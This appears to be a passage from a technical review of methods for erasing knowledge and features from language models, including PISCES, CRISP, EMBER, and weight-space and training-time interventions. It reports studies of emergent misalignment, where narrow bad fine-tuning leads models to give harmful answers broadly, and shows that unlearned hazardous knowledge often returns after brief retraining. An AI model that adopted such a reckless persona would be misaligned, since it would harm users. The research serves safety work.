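A later test suggests that PISCES leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, which shares two authors with the PISCES paper, compared open questions with multiple-choice questions on eight topics. With settings chosen for multiple choice, PISCES cut Llama's accuracy on open questions from 74.5% to 5.3%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 51.5%, where chance is 25%. Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.5%. With settings chosen for open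 questions, Llama still scored 76.0% on multiple choice.

The edited models could often recognise answers they no longer produced. This fits PISCES's method of choosing features by the words they promote, which can miss features that help a model understand a topic without promoting its words.

### CRISP

An editor can also use the features as a training signal instead of cutting them out of the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) starts with two collections of texts, one on a hazardous subject and one on a closely related harmless subject. It selects autoencoder features that are active on many more tokens in the hazardous collection and whose total activation is also much higher there.

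CRISP then fine-tunes the model through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. The training aims to lower the selected features' activations on the hazardous texts while preserving the residual stream on the harmless texts and the final layer's state on about 20 benign sentences about the subject. Unlike PISCES, CRISP can therefore learn to suppress a feature in one context and leave it alone in another.

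On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the biosecurity part from 68.3% to 30.9%, while RMU lowered it to 34.5%. Accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. CRISP also made the model's writing about infections and similar subjects less fluent. A language model rated its fluency at 0.77 out of 2, down from 1.24, compared with 0.56 for RMU.

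This approach has a weakness because the training measures each feature through a fixed encoder. Fine-tuning can lower the measured activation either by removing the information or by moving it into a form the encoder doesn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed form and that they can't guarantee complete removal.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* reports that CRISP lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy across 18 topics from 84.4% to 36.9%, but brief retraining raised it back to 76%.

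### EMBER: the part in the token embeddings

PISCES edits only MLPs, and RMU and CRISP also work mainly through the layers. But the embedding of the token "Hogwarts" already carries information about Hogwarts before any layer acts on it. If this information survives the edit, the model has less to relearn during retraining.

EMBER, the embedding edit from *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, looks for the part that a topic's tokens share. It takes every token that occurs in 300 sentences about the topic and 300 unrelated sentences, arranges their embeddings as the columns of a matrix A, and searches for a factorisation

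A ≈ ZY.

The columns of Z are shared directions, 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama. Each entry of Y gives the amount of one direction in one token's embedding. The algorithm alternates between finding the best Z for the current Y and the best Y for the current Z. After each update of Y, it keeps only the largest 1% of coefficients for each direction, so each direction appears in the embeddings of only a small group of tokens.

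A direction counts as part of the topic if its average coefficient on tokens found only in the topic's sentences is more than twice the average on tokens found only in the others. A language model must also agree that the direction's tokens belong to the topic. This left 1.7 directions per topic in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama, on average. The edit to a token's embedding e is

e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …),

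where the sum includes only the topic's directions. If the embedding of "Harry" were one unit of a Harry Potter direction plus four units of an English first-name direction, δ = 1 would leave just the four units for names. Something like this seems to happen in practice. After an edit that combined EMBER with changes to the MLPs, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in Harry Potter it requested more context.

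Editing only the embeddings, for at most 174 tokens per topic, reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, to the same embeddings left accuracy at 76.9%, and replacing them with the average embedding left it at 69.6%. The researchers conclude that the edit has to target the right direction.

The second control also casts doubt on how much of the effect comes from deletion. Replacing an embedding with the average embedding should remove the topic's component along with everything else specific to the token. If deletion were the main cause, this control should have worked at least as well as EMBER. EMBER kept getting more effective until δ reached about 50, so most of its extra effect probably comes from subtracting far more of the topic's component than the embedding contained.

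On Llama, combining EMBER with other methods gave these results, in plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

| Edit | Target topic | Similar topics | Target topic after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% | n/a |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 52% |
| MLP projection + EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 35% |

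Adding EMBER to RMU barely changed accuracy on the target topic before retraining but made a large difference afterwards, so testing only before retraining would have missed its main benefit. Accuracy on similar topics also rose, probably because the researchers retuned the combined edits and the changes to the layers could be weaker. On open questions, however, adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP made removal slightly worse. With RMU, for example, Llama's accuracy on the target topic rose from 4.2% to 8.1%.

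The edit can also damage unrelated uses of a word. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Such failures mostly affected words that rarely occur outside the topic, and methods that did not edit the embeddings showed the same pattern. EMBER found its tokens in English Wikipedia, so the topic's names in other languages may keep their original embeddings.

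### When the features are wrong

All these methods depend on finding features that match the target. For uranium, the autoencoder features that PISCES used represented nuclear matters in general, and Gemma kept 36.8% of its original accuracy on the topic. For golf, all nine features matched, and Gemma kept 3.8%. Across the eleven topics, remaining accuracy tended to be lower when the features matched better (a correlation of −0.72).

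Removals that used more features also tended to leave less general knowledge intact (a correlation of −0.64). Removing guns took 17 features, the most of any topic, and left Gemma with 84.9% of its score on general knowledge and 64.5% of its score on similar topics. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the losses to accumulated rebuilding errors. The loss on similar topics could also mean that guns share features with those topics, and eleven topics are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

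Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that PISCES doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, so a better way of splitting vectors could replace them. That would help with topics like uranium, but it may not make removal last. Golf had some of the best features, yet retraining brought Gemma's accuracy on it back to 76.9% of the original.

Feature labels can also be misleading. Two of the features that CRISP selected as hazardous in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flower" feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. CRISP selected them correctly, but an editor who trusted the labels would have left them out. If the features combine these subjects, though, suppressing them may also affect what the model writes about flowers or financial crises, and CRISP's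 training protects only the kinds of text in its harmless collection.

The number of directions also affects the result. In a test of EMBER on eight topics, Llama's accuracy after the edit was 28.3% with 200 directions and 54.3% with 400. The researchers note that a poor choice mostly weakened the removal and did little harm to other knowledge.

They did not use an autoencoder on the embeddings because autoencoders gave worse results. One trained on ordinary activations yielded usable features for only four of the eight topics. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft, whereas the factorisation found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore. Autoencoders trained on the embeddings found features for more topics but erased them much less well than EMBER did.

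### Splitting the weights themselves

PISCES splits weights using features that a sparse autoencoder learned from activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the weights directly. They treat all of a model's weights as one long vector and look for component vectors that add up to it. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if the fact involves neurons in several layers. Subtracting that component should remove the fact without affecting the model's behavior on inputs that don't use it.

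Adding up to the original weights isn't enough to identify the right components, as the toy model shows. Its module A receives the unwanted feature a and the wanted signal b, and writes (a, b, 0). There are many ways to split A into two pieces, including these:

- One piece writes a along (1, 0, 0), and the other writes b along (0, 1, 0).
- One piece writes (a + b)/2 along (1, 1, 0), and the other writes (a − b)/2 along (1, −1, 0).

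Both splits add up to A exactly. With the first, an editor can delete A's piece for a and module B's copy of a. For a = 2 and b = 5, this leaves the stream at (0, 5, 0) and the score at 5, as required, and a never appears in the stream. With the second split, deleting A's first piece and B's copy leaves the stream at (−1.5, 1.5, 0) and the score at −1.5.

Braun and colleagues therefore add two more requirements. The model should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. If a and b rarely occur together, the first requirement favours the correct split, because an input with only a needs one of A's pieces instead of two.

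Earlier experiments used toy models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction the piece reads and u is the direction it writes. Deleting one piece is narrower than static projection, because other pieces can still write along u in response to other inputs.

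A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. During training, the method weakens or deletes the remaining pieces and penalises any change in the output. It tries both random combinations and combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. It tests combinations because two pieces might cancel each other. Deleting both would then change nothing, but deleting only one would change the output, so an editor needs to know about such pairs.

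The split produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. The split excluded the embedding and unembedding matrices.

On the prompt "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting one piece from a layer 3 MLP lowered this to 0.158, deleting one from layer 2 lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The lost probability went to other closing symbols such as ")", so the two pieces seem to help the model choose the right kind of bracket. This is only one prompt, and the full computation is much larger. A search for the pieces involved in predicting ">" after the shorter prompt "< u" kept 162.

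The split also leaves errors. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the supposedly unimportant pieces, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when they kept only the important ones. They estimate that the original model had passed a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and the higher losses after about 8–12%. A determined search could also find combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose deletion completely wrecked the output.

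Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but argue against aiming for perfect robustness, because a search of this kind can exploit tiny random effects in parts the model is barely using. They think the split needs to hold for the deletions people actually want to make. That is reasonable for an editor who can test the chosen deletion, but it means the labels "important" and "unimportant" can't replace the test.

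Neither paper tries to remove a whole topic. The closest thing to a practical edit changed the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but adapters trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Adapters trained on only ten examples did less damage than the manual edit to nearby text, but more to text elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, since they chose emoticons after a few pieces seemed to handle nothing else.

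## The case that editing finished weights only suppresses a feature

The methods described so far search a finished model for the weights that carry a feature. The argument against them is that by the end of training, many matrices write the feature to the residual stream and many more read it, so editing a few of them may weaken the feature without removing it. On this view, the intervention should happen during training, before the feature is established.

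The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 48 layers and a residual stream of width 5,120. Nadaf tried to block the same feature during training, at run time and in the weights. Only one method, applied during training, worked completely.

### A persona that was there before the bad training

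The feature is a reckless persona. A chat model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf's explanation is that the bad examples are evidence about who is speaking. The model already represents what a reckless speaker is like, and fine-tuning makes it adopt that persona everywhere.

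To find this representation, Nadaf had the original model answer questions under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the prompt's description of the writer. The main directions of these differences form a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf saved these subspaces before fine-tuning any model on bad advice.

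The subspace affects behaviour. Adding its leading direction to the original model's activations, at 30% of their typical length, made 45.4% of answers misaligned. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

### Blocking the persona during and after fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and projected the persona subspace out of the activations at the three layers on every training pass. The projection also blocked the gradient along the subspace, so training could not push earlier layers to write to it. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the tests measured what the weights had learned.

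A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Answers about the fine-tuning topic did not count. Each row below has its own comparison because the training set-ups differed.

| Where the persona subspace was blocked | Misaligned answers | Without blocking | Random subspace blocked |
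| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Weight gradients, during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% | n/a |
| Activations, at run time after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

The first row shows a large effect with a good control. The effect also held when Nadaf trained for a second epoch (0.02%, against 25.3% without the projection) and when the training data was about extreme sports (0.0%, against 25.9%).

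The second row is more surprising. Nadaf trained only the writer matrices and removed the part of each gradient that would have changed what they write along the persona subspace. This had no effect, probably because it leaves in place what the writers already write along the subspace. If training changes what earlier modules write in other directions, the activation inside a later module changes. That module's writer matrix W then writes a different amount along the persona subspace, even though that part of W is the same as before. Static projection instead sets that part of W to zero.

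Run-time projection after fine-tuning removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Nadaf gives two possible reasons why the rest remained, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The trained model may also express the persona through other routes, or projecting at generation time may be a weaker operation than projecting throughout training.

### Three edits to the weights

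Nadaf then tried three weight edits, each using the static projection formula to project directions out of writer matrices. Nadaf evaluated the edits by a margin rather than by having the edited model write answers for the judge. The margin is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, in natural-log units (nats). A higher margin means the model leans more towards the misaligned answer.

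In the first edit, Nadaf tried to remove the model's disposition to be a bad assistant while keeping its ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf found a direction for each and subtracted from the first its component along the second, which barely changed the first. Projecting the result out of the original model's writers at layers 18, 24 and 30 lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 nats. But it lowered the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46, so the edit weakened the ability more than the disposition. The difference between the two drops was −0.23, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35, which is too wide to show that no selective edit exists. It's also unclear how much there was to remove, because the original model had given no misaligned answers in 400 attempts.

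Nadaf made the second edit to models that were actually misaligned. Turner and colleagues had published three low-rank adapters for the same Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf removed the part of each adapter's weight change that writes along the persona subspace. Each complete adapter had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats, and removing that part lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats.

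This edit failed because it removed almost nothing. Only about 0.3% of each weight change lay in the persona subspace, which has 12 dimensions combined across the three layers. On average, 12 random dimensions out of 5,120 would contain about 0.2%. Fine-tuning had made the model write more of the persona while barely changing the weights that write directly along the subspace, which fits the failure of the gradient projection.

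The third edit projected all 12 dimensions out of six matrices in the original model, namely the attention output and MLP down projections at layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then used a re-injection test to check whether the edit had removed the persona or only hidden it.

### The re-injection test

The test adds the removed direction back to the activations in rising doses and compares the edited model's response with the original's. It needs no retraining. Nadaf's version works as follows:

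1. Add the leading persona direction to the stream at each of the three layers. A dose of 0.15 means 15% of the typical length of an activation at that layer.
2. Measure the misalignment margin on 75 questions at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30.
3. Record the onset, which is the lowest dose that raises the average margin by more than 4 nats above the same model's margin at dose 0.
4. Fit a line to find how fast the margin rises with dose.

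If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model should need a larger dose or respond less to each dose. It did neither.

| Model and injected direction | Onset | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited, persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited, random | never reached | 1.1 |

The edited model's response was 1.21 times as steep as the original's, with an interval of 1.12 to 1.37. The two models had equal onsets, but this result is coarser because the doses were 0.075 apart.

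Nadaf also checked whether the persona had moved to a new direction by repeating the extraction on the edited model. At each layer, the leading direction lay about 97% inside the subspace the edit had cleared and had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original direction. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the persona without removing it.

### How the subspace came back

This result doesn't contradict the proof for static projection, because the proof assumes that the editor projects the embedding and every writer matrix. Qwen2.5-14B has 96 writer matrices, two in each layer, and this edit changed six. The earlier layers could still write along the persona subspace, and the stream carried whatever they wrote into layer 18. Nadaf acknowledges this possibility.

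The persona did not have to be relearned to appear in the cleared subspace, although Nadaf describes it as having "re-formed" there. The edited model had no further training, and its other 90 writer matrices worked as they had before the edit. The 97% measures the direction of the remaining difference, not its strength, so a much weaker signal in the same direction would give the same figure.

A complete edit would have kept the persona directions out of the stream at every layer, and the second extraction would then have found nothing inside the cleared subspace. It might still have failed the re-injection test, because injection adds the direction directly to the stream, bypassing the modules that normally write to it. Any later module that could read the direction before the edit can still read it.

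In the toy model, projecting (1, 0, 1)/√2 out of both modules leaves only the wanted signal, b, in the score. Adding t units of that direction to the final stream then raises the score, 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, by (2t + t)/√2, or about 2.1t, the same amount as in the unedited model. An edit can therefore completely remove the feature's effect on the score and still fail the re-injection test at the same dose as the unedited model.

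The test measures whether the rest of the model still responds to a direction, which is useful if someone might add the direction back, but not whether the edited model would ever produce that direction by itself. Passing the test would generally require also editing the matrices that read the stream. The response may be steeper after the edit because the components that write to the stream at layers 24 and 30 partly cancel an injected direction in the original model and can't do so in the edited one.

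### How far the evidence reaches

Nadaf's results show that three particular edits failed. They are much weaker evidence that every edit to finished weights must fail.

All three edits took a subspace measured in the activations and projected it out of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. DV-Lens uses a Jacobian to find which weights control a word, but none of the edits did this for the persona. Nadaf calls this a gap and says the calculation would take one backward pass per question.

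Nadaf also built a different, more promising target from the three published adapters, an eight-dimensional subspace where their weight changes were concentrated. An ordinary fine-tune put 17.1% of its change to the writers there, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Preventing a fine-tune from writing in this subspace lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The removal was not clean, because it also cut the margin for portraying bad characters from 9.3 to 3.5. But it shows that the choice of weight directions matters. Nadaf did not try projecting this subspace out of a finished model.

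Only the second edit started from a misaligned model, while the other two changed the original, well-behaved one. The evidence that finished weights are hard to edit therefore depends heavily on an edit that removed 0.3% of the weight change. No judge evaluated any answers from the edited models. Nadaf reports a perplexity of 17.3 on ordinary text for the third edited model but gives no figure for the original.

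The successful intervention also stopped the model from giving the risky financial advice it was supposed to learn to give. Such advice appeared in 90.2% of the relevant answers without the projection and in none with it. Nadaf points out that the experiment can't distinguish removing a misaligned persona from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all. Both rates come from the same alignment score, so anything that raises the score across the board lowers both. A separate test of whether the model could still portray bad characters would have helped, but Nadaf didn't run it on this model.

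The projection was on during training and off during testing, so the model may instead have learned to give bad advice in a way that works only while the projection is on. Testing the model with the projection on would check this.

It's also doubtful whether this intervention counts as removal. The persona subspace was in the model before fine-tuning, and the projection stopped fine-tuning from using it. Nadaf does not report a re-injection test on the protected model. If re-injecting the persona direction affected that model as it does the original, the intervention would fail the standard that the third weight edit failed.

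This evidence all comes from one model at one size, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. Nadaf summarises a partial replication of the training-time result, in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) projected a persona direction out of activations during fine-tuning on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. Their model kept its narrow coding skill, which suggests that losing the trained skill isn't inevitable. In a larger model with all its weights trained, misalignment fell only from 21.4% to 9.8%.

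### Choosing what to block during training

Like Nadaf's method, concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) projects directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, but it finds them by comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned. The candidates are either the main directions of the difference or sparse autoencoder features, and a person inspects them and chooses which to remove.

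Nadaf reports that this reduced misalignment by a factor of up to about ten, with large differences between models. A person had to choose the directions, because projecting out the leading ones without inspecting them also removed the misalignment but destroyed the model's ability to do the task it was meant to learn. Casademunt and colleagues also found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked equally well, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

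### Penalties that training gets around

A gentler approach is to leave the feature available during training but penalise the model for using it more. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits. They penalised changes along a trait's direction. According to Nadaf, the penalty failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

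Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had more success, at least at first. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned version of itself and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned model better behaved. During fine-tuning they added a penalty for each feature that had risen in the misaligned model,

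λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's current strength, z₀ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Features that had fallen got the reverse penalty. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction.

Across six kinds of bad training data, this cut misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. The narrow task was to give bad advice or write insecure code, so the broad misalignment was largely separable from the narrow behaviour in this model. Nadaf's total loss of the trained behaviour therefore looks more like an effect of that particular projection than something unavoidable.

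These results come from a single epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations:

- The features might have changed their meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which is mild evidence against this.
- Layers after the penalty might have learned to produce the behaviour by themselves. But it also returned when the researchers froze all of those layers.
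- Earlier layers might have found other directions at layer 20 that the penalty didn't cover. Replacing the layer's activations with the original model's while it wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present there. A new search of the same layer also found further features that could control the behaviour.

The third explanation fits best, because adding the new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training. The failure resembles projecting out one copy of a feature and missing another, except that here the second copy formed during the long training. Intervening during training therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of incomplete coverage. Nadaf's projection remained effective for a second epoch, but the two experiments used different models and features, so we can't conclude from them whether projection is generally harder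 to get around than a penalty.

Pushing the model away from a feature during training can be worse than doing nothing. Nadaf reports that in another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, subtracting a scaled persona direction throughout training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training overcompensating for the subtraction. By the same logic, adding the unwanted persona vector during fine-tuning and leaving it out at deployment can help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the vector is added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this method with their own penalty and found that the penalty gave a better balance between reducing misalignment and keeping the trained task.

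### Giving a concept a place from which it can be deleted

All of these training methods need to find a feature wherever the model has learned to represent it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead choose before training where a concept should go. They tested this on very small networks that compress a colour into a vector of four or five numbers, scale the vector to length 1 and reconstruct the colour from it.

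To place red in the first dimension, they labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red and added a penalty of

1 − z·v

for those examples, where z is the compressed vector and v = (1, 0, 0, …). The penalty is zero when z points exactly along v. Another penalty spreads the examples out so that they don't all crowd together. After training, the researchers deleted red by setting to zero all the weights that write or read the first dimension.

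Attracting red to one dimension still left other colours free to use it. In a four-dimensional network, deleting that dimension raised the reconstruction error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, which is the opposite of red and probably lay at the dimension's negative end. Fraser and Wielopolski then added penalties that pushed every example away from the red dimension, most strongly early in training, while the labelled examples still pulled red towards it. In the resulting five-dimensional network, deleting the dimension raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the errors for cyan and the other colours they tested unchanged. Random output colours would give an average error of about 0.33 for red, so the network had lost red about as completely as this measure can show.

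This deletion would also pass a re-injection test. The decoder's weights for the first dimension are zero, so adding a value back to that dimension after the rescaling step has no effect. Nadaf's third edit, by contrast, changed only writers and left every reader intact.

The results come from the best network in each set of 60 training runs, and deletion was considerably more selective in some runs than in others. Extending the method from colours to language would be a large step, and Fraser and Wielopolski have not tried it on a transformer. They note that a transformer's residual connections might let information bypass the reserved dimension. They also warn that inputs that used to activate the deleted dimension may produce unusually short vectors before rescaling, which could show an attacker what the developer had removed.

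## Does zeroing a direction stop the feature from acting?

A complete static projection keeps the residual stream at zero along a chosen direction, but the feature may still affect the output. The edit changes the input to later modules, and the resulting changes in their outputs can undo part of the edit's effect or add to it. Static projection doesn't account for these responses, while a Jacobian-based edit does, at least for small changes.

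### One edited component

Khemais proves that, for a single component, projecting a direction out of the weights gives the same result as projecting it out at run time. The weight edit removes the direction from the component's writer matrix before the model runs. The run-time edit removes it from the component's output and recomputes everything after it. Neither edit changes the earlier layers, so by the static projection formula the component writes the same vector either way, and every later module receives the same input.

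Khemais checked this on five small transformers. The two procedures never differed by more than 0.000008 logits (the units of token scores), while the measured score was typically 4 to 8 logits. When Khemais estimated the direction from different data for one of the procedures, the gap reached 6.6 logits, so the test could detect a mismatch. A researcher can therefore test an edit to one component at run time and expect the same behaviour when the edit is made in the saved weights.

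### Two edits in the same layer

Editing an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Let h be the stream after attention, e the part of the head's output that the edit removes, and g the normalisation and MLP together. Adding up the components' separate contributions assumes that the MLP still outputs g(h). Its output actually changes by

g(h − e) − g(h) = −Ge + remainder,

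where G is the Jacobian of g at h. Khemais calls this change the interaction, and proves that the remainder is at most a constant times the squared length of e. If the editor also projects a direction out of the MLP's output, the same projection applies to the interaction.

Editing only the head generally produces an interaction, but editing only the MLP does not, because the MLP's input stays the same. A pulled-back direction accounts for the −Ge term, which static projection omits.

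Interactions can change the kind of effect an edit has, as well as its size. Khemais trained the small transformers to look up the value paired with a key. One marker came before the key itself, and another came before a stand-in that the model had to convert to the key first. In one network, editing a single head made the model convert real keys as if they were stand-ins on 93% of the relevant questions, while it still handled stand-ins correctly. Editing the MLP in the same layer as well made the model handle real keys correctly but treat 97.7% of stand-ins as real keys.

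Across 39 combinations of edits, the sum of the individual effects tended to predict the combined effect less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to the other 25. A large interaction is therefore a warning that the sum may predict poorly, but no level of interaction is known to be safe.

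### Edits in different layers

A further remainder appears when the edits are in different layers. For two edited layers, four runs of the model are enough to measure it:

remainder = score with both edits − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither.

If the unedited score is 10 and the separate edits lower it to 7 and 8, independent edits would together lower it to 5. If both edits together actually lower it to 6, the remainder is 1.

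*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais's companion paper, proves that the total error of the sum-of-parts prediction equals the same-layer interactions, carried forward to the output, plus this remainder. On the small transformers, the remainder's median size was 0.59 logits, about twice that of the same-layer part (0.31) or the total error (0.30). The two parts often cancelled. For one pair of heads, the same-layer part had a median of 3.85 logits but the total only 0.11, so measuring same-layer interactions alone would have greatly overstated the error.

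Predicting the remainder without running the edited model requires a limit on how strongly the layers in between can pass on a change. Khemais derives one for a single attention head. Suppose the head gives an earlier token attention weight p, the token's value vector is v, and the head's total output is o. Changing that token's normalised vector changes v, and also changes how much attention the token receives, which moves o towards or away from v. For a small change, the output moves by at most

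p‖W_V‖ + p‖v − o‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖q‖/√k

times the size of the change. Here q is the query vector, k is the head's width, and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.

Khemais tested the limit on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained chat model, at 12 sites with 24 random changes each. No response exceeded the limit, which was 12 to 111 times larger than the largest response observed, with a median of 71. Random changes seldom point in the most sensitive direction, so the test probably makes the limit look looser than it is and could easily miss a violation. A version of the limit computed from the weights alone was typically about 170,000 times too large.

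Errors like these multiply across layers, so an overestimate by a factor of 71 in each of three layers would make the combined limit about 360,000 times too large. Khemais doesn't combine the limits across layers, and there is still no useful bound on the cross-layer remainder.

Khemais also measured interactions directly in Qwen, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For each of five pairs of names, a search found up to six components that carried the answer. One head in layer 25 appeared in all five sets. In the three sets that contained both a head and an MLP, the effect of zeroing the two together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size.

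These figures show that interactions occur in a real language model, but they don't test the same-layer formula, because none of the pairs combined a head with the MLP in its own layer. Khemais also zeroed the components' entire outputs, and projecting out one direction might produce smaller interactions.

### Swapping an activation is different from deleting it

Researchers often use activation patching to choose which components to edit. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Khemais shows that patching and deletion measure different things. If a component adds α_A to the score on input A and α_B on input B, patching A's activation into B changes B's score by α_A − α_B, while deleting the component changes it by −α_B.

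Suppose two components each add 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the model answers "yes" when the total is positive. The totals are 2 for A ("yes") and −1 for B ("no"). Changing one component on input B gives:

- patching: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer becomes "yes"
- deleting: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer is still "no"

Each component looks decisive when patched but unnecessary when deleted. No component compensates for another here, because the untouched one adds −0.5 in every case.

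The same thing happened in another of the small transformers. Patching one MLP moved the score slightly past the other input's score and changed 85% of the answers. But after a weight edit to the same MLP, the network still answered 57% of those questions correctly.

Interactions between components also affect patching results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's estimated effect includes a term that depends on the state of the other components. In GPT-2, this caused patching to miss some components and overstate the importance of others. Anyone who plans to delete something should therefore test the deletion itself, even if patching found the target.

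### How later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model compensated for edits to earlier ones. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, lowered it less after the edit. On average, these changes offset only part of the edit's effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with missing parts doesn't explain the compensation.

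*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this more clearly for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

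Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the unedited model. Deleting either has no effect, and the derivative of the output with respect to either is zero. A Jacobian computed before the edit therefore can't identify such a backup.

One way to find backup components is to remove the main components first and then see which others have become more important. This method ranked the known backups well above other heads (an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the unedited model). The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

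Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a response to damage at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by degrees. Other components' contributions followed a straight line:

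contribution = own part + slope × dose.

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal even in the unedited model, so deleting the signal also removes this effect.

Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at other doses between −1 and 1 fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance. The responses flattened beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the share with negative slopes may differ among other components. They also studied only this task.

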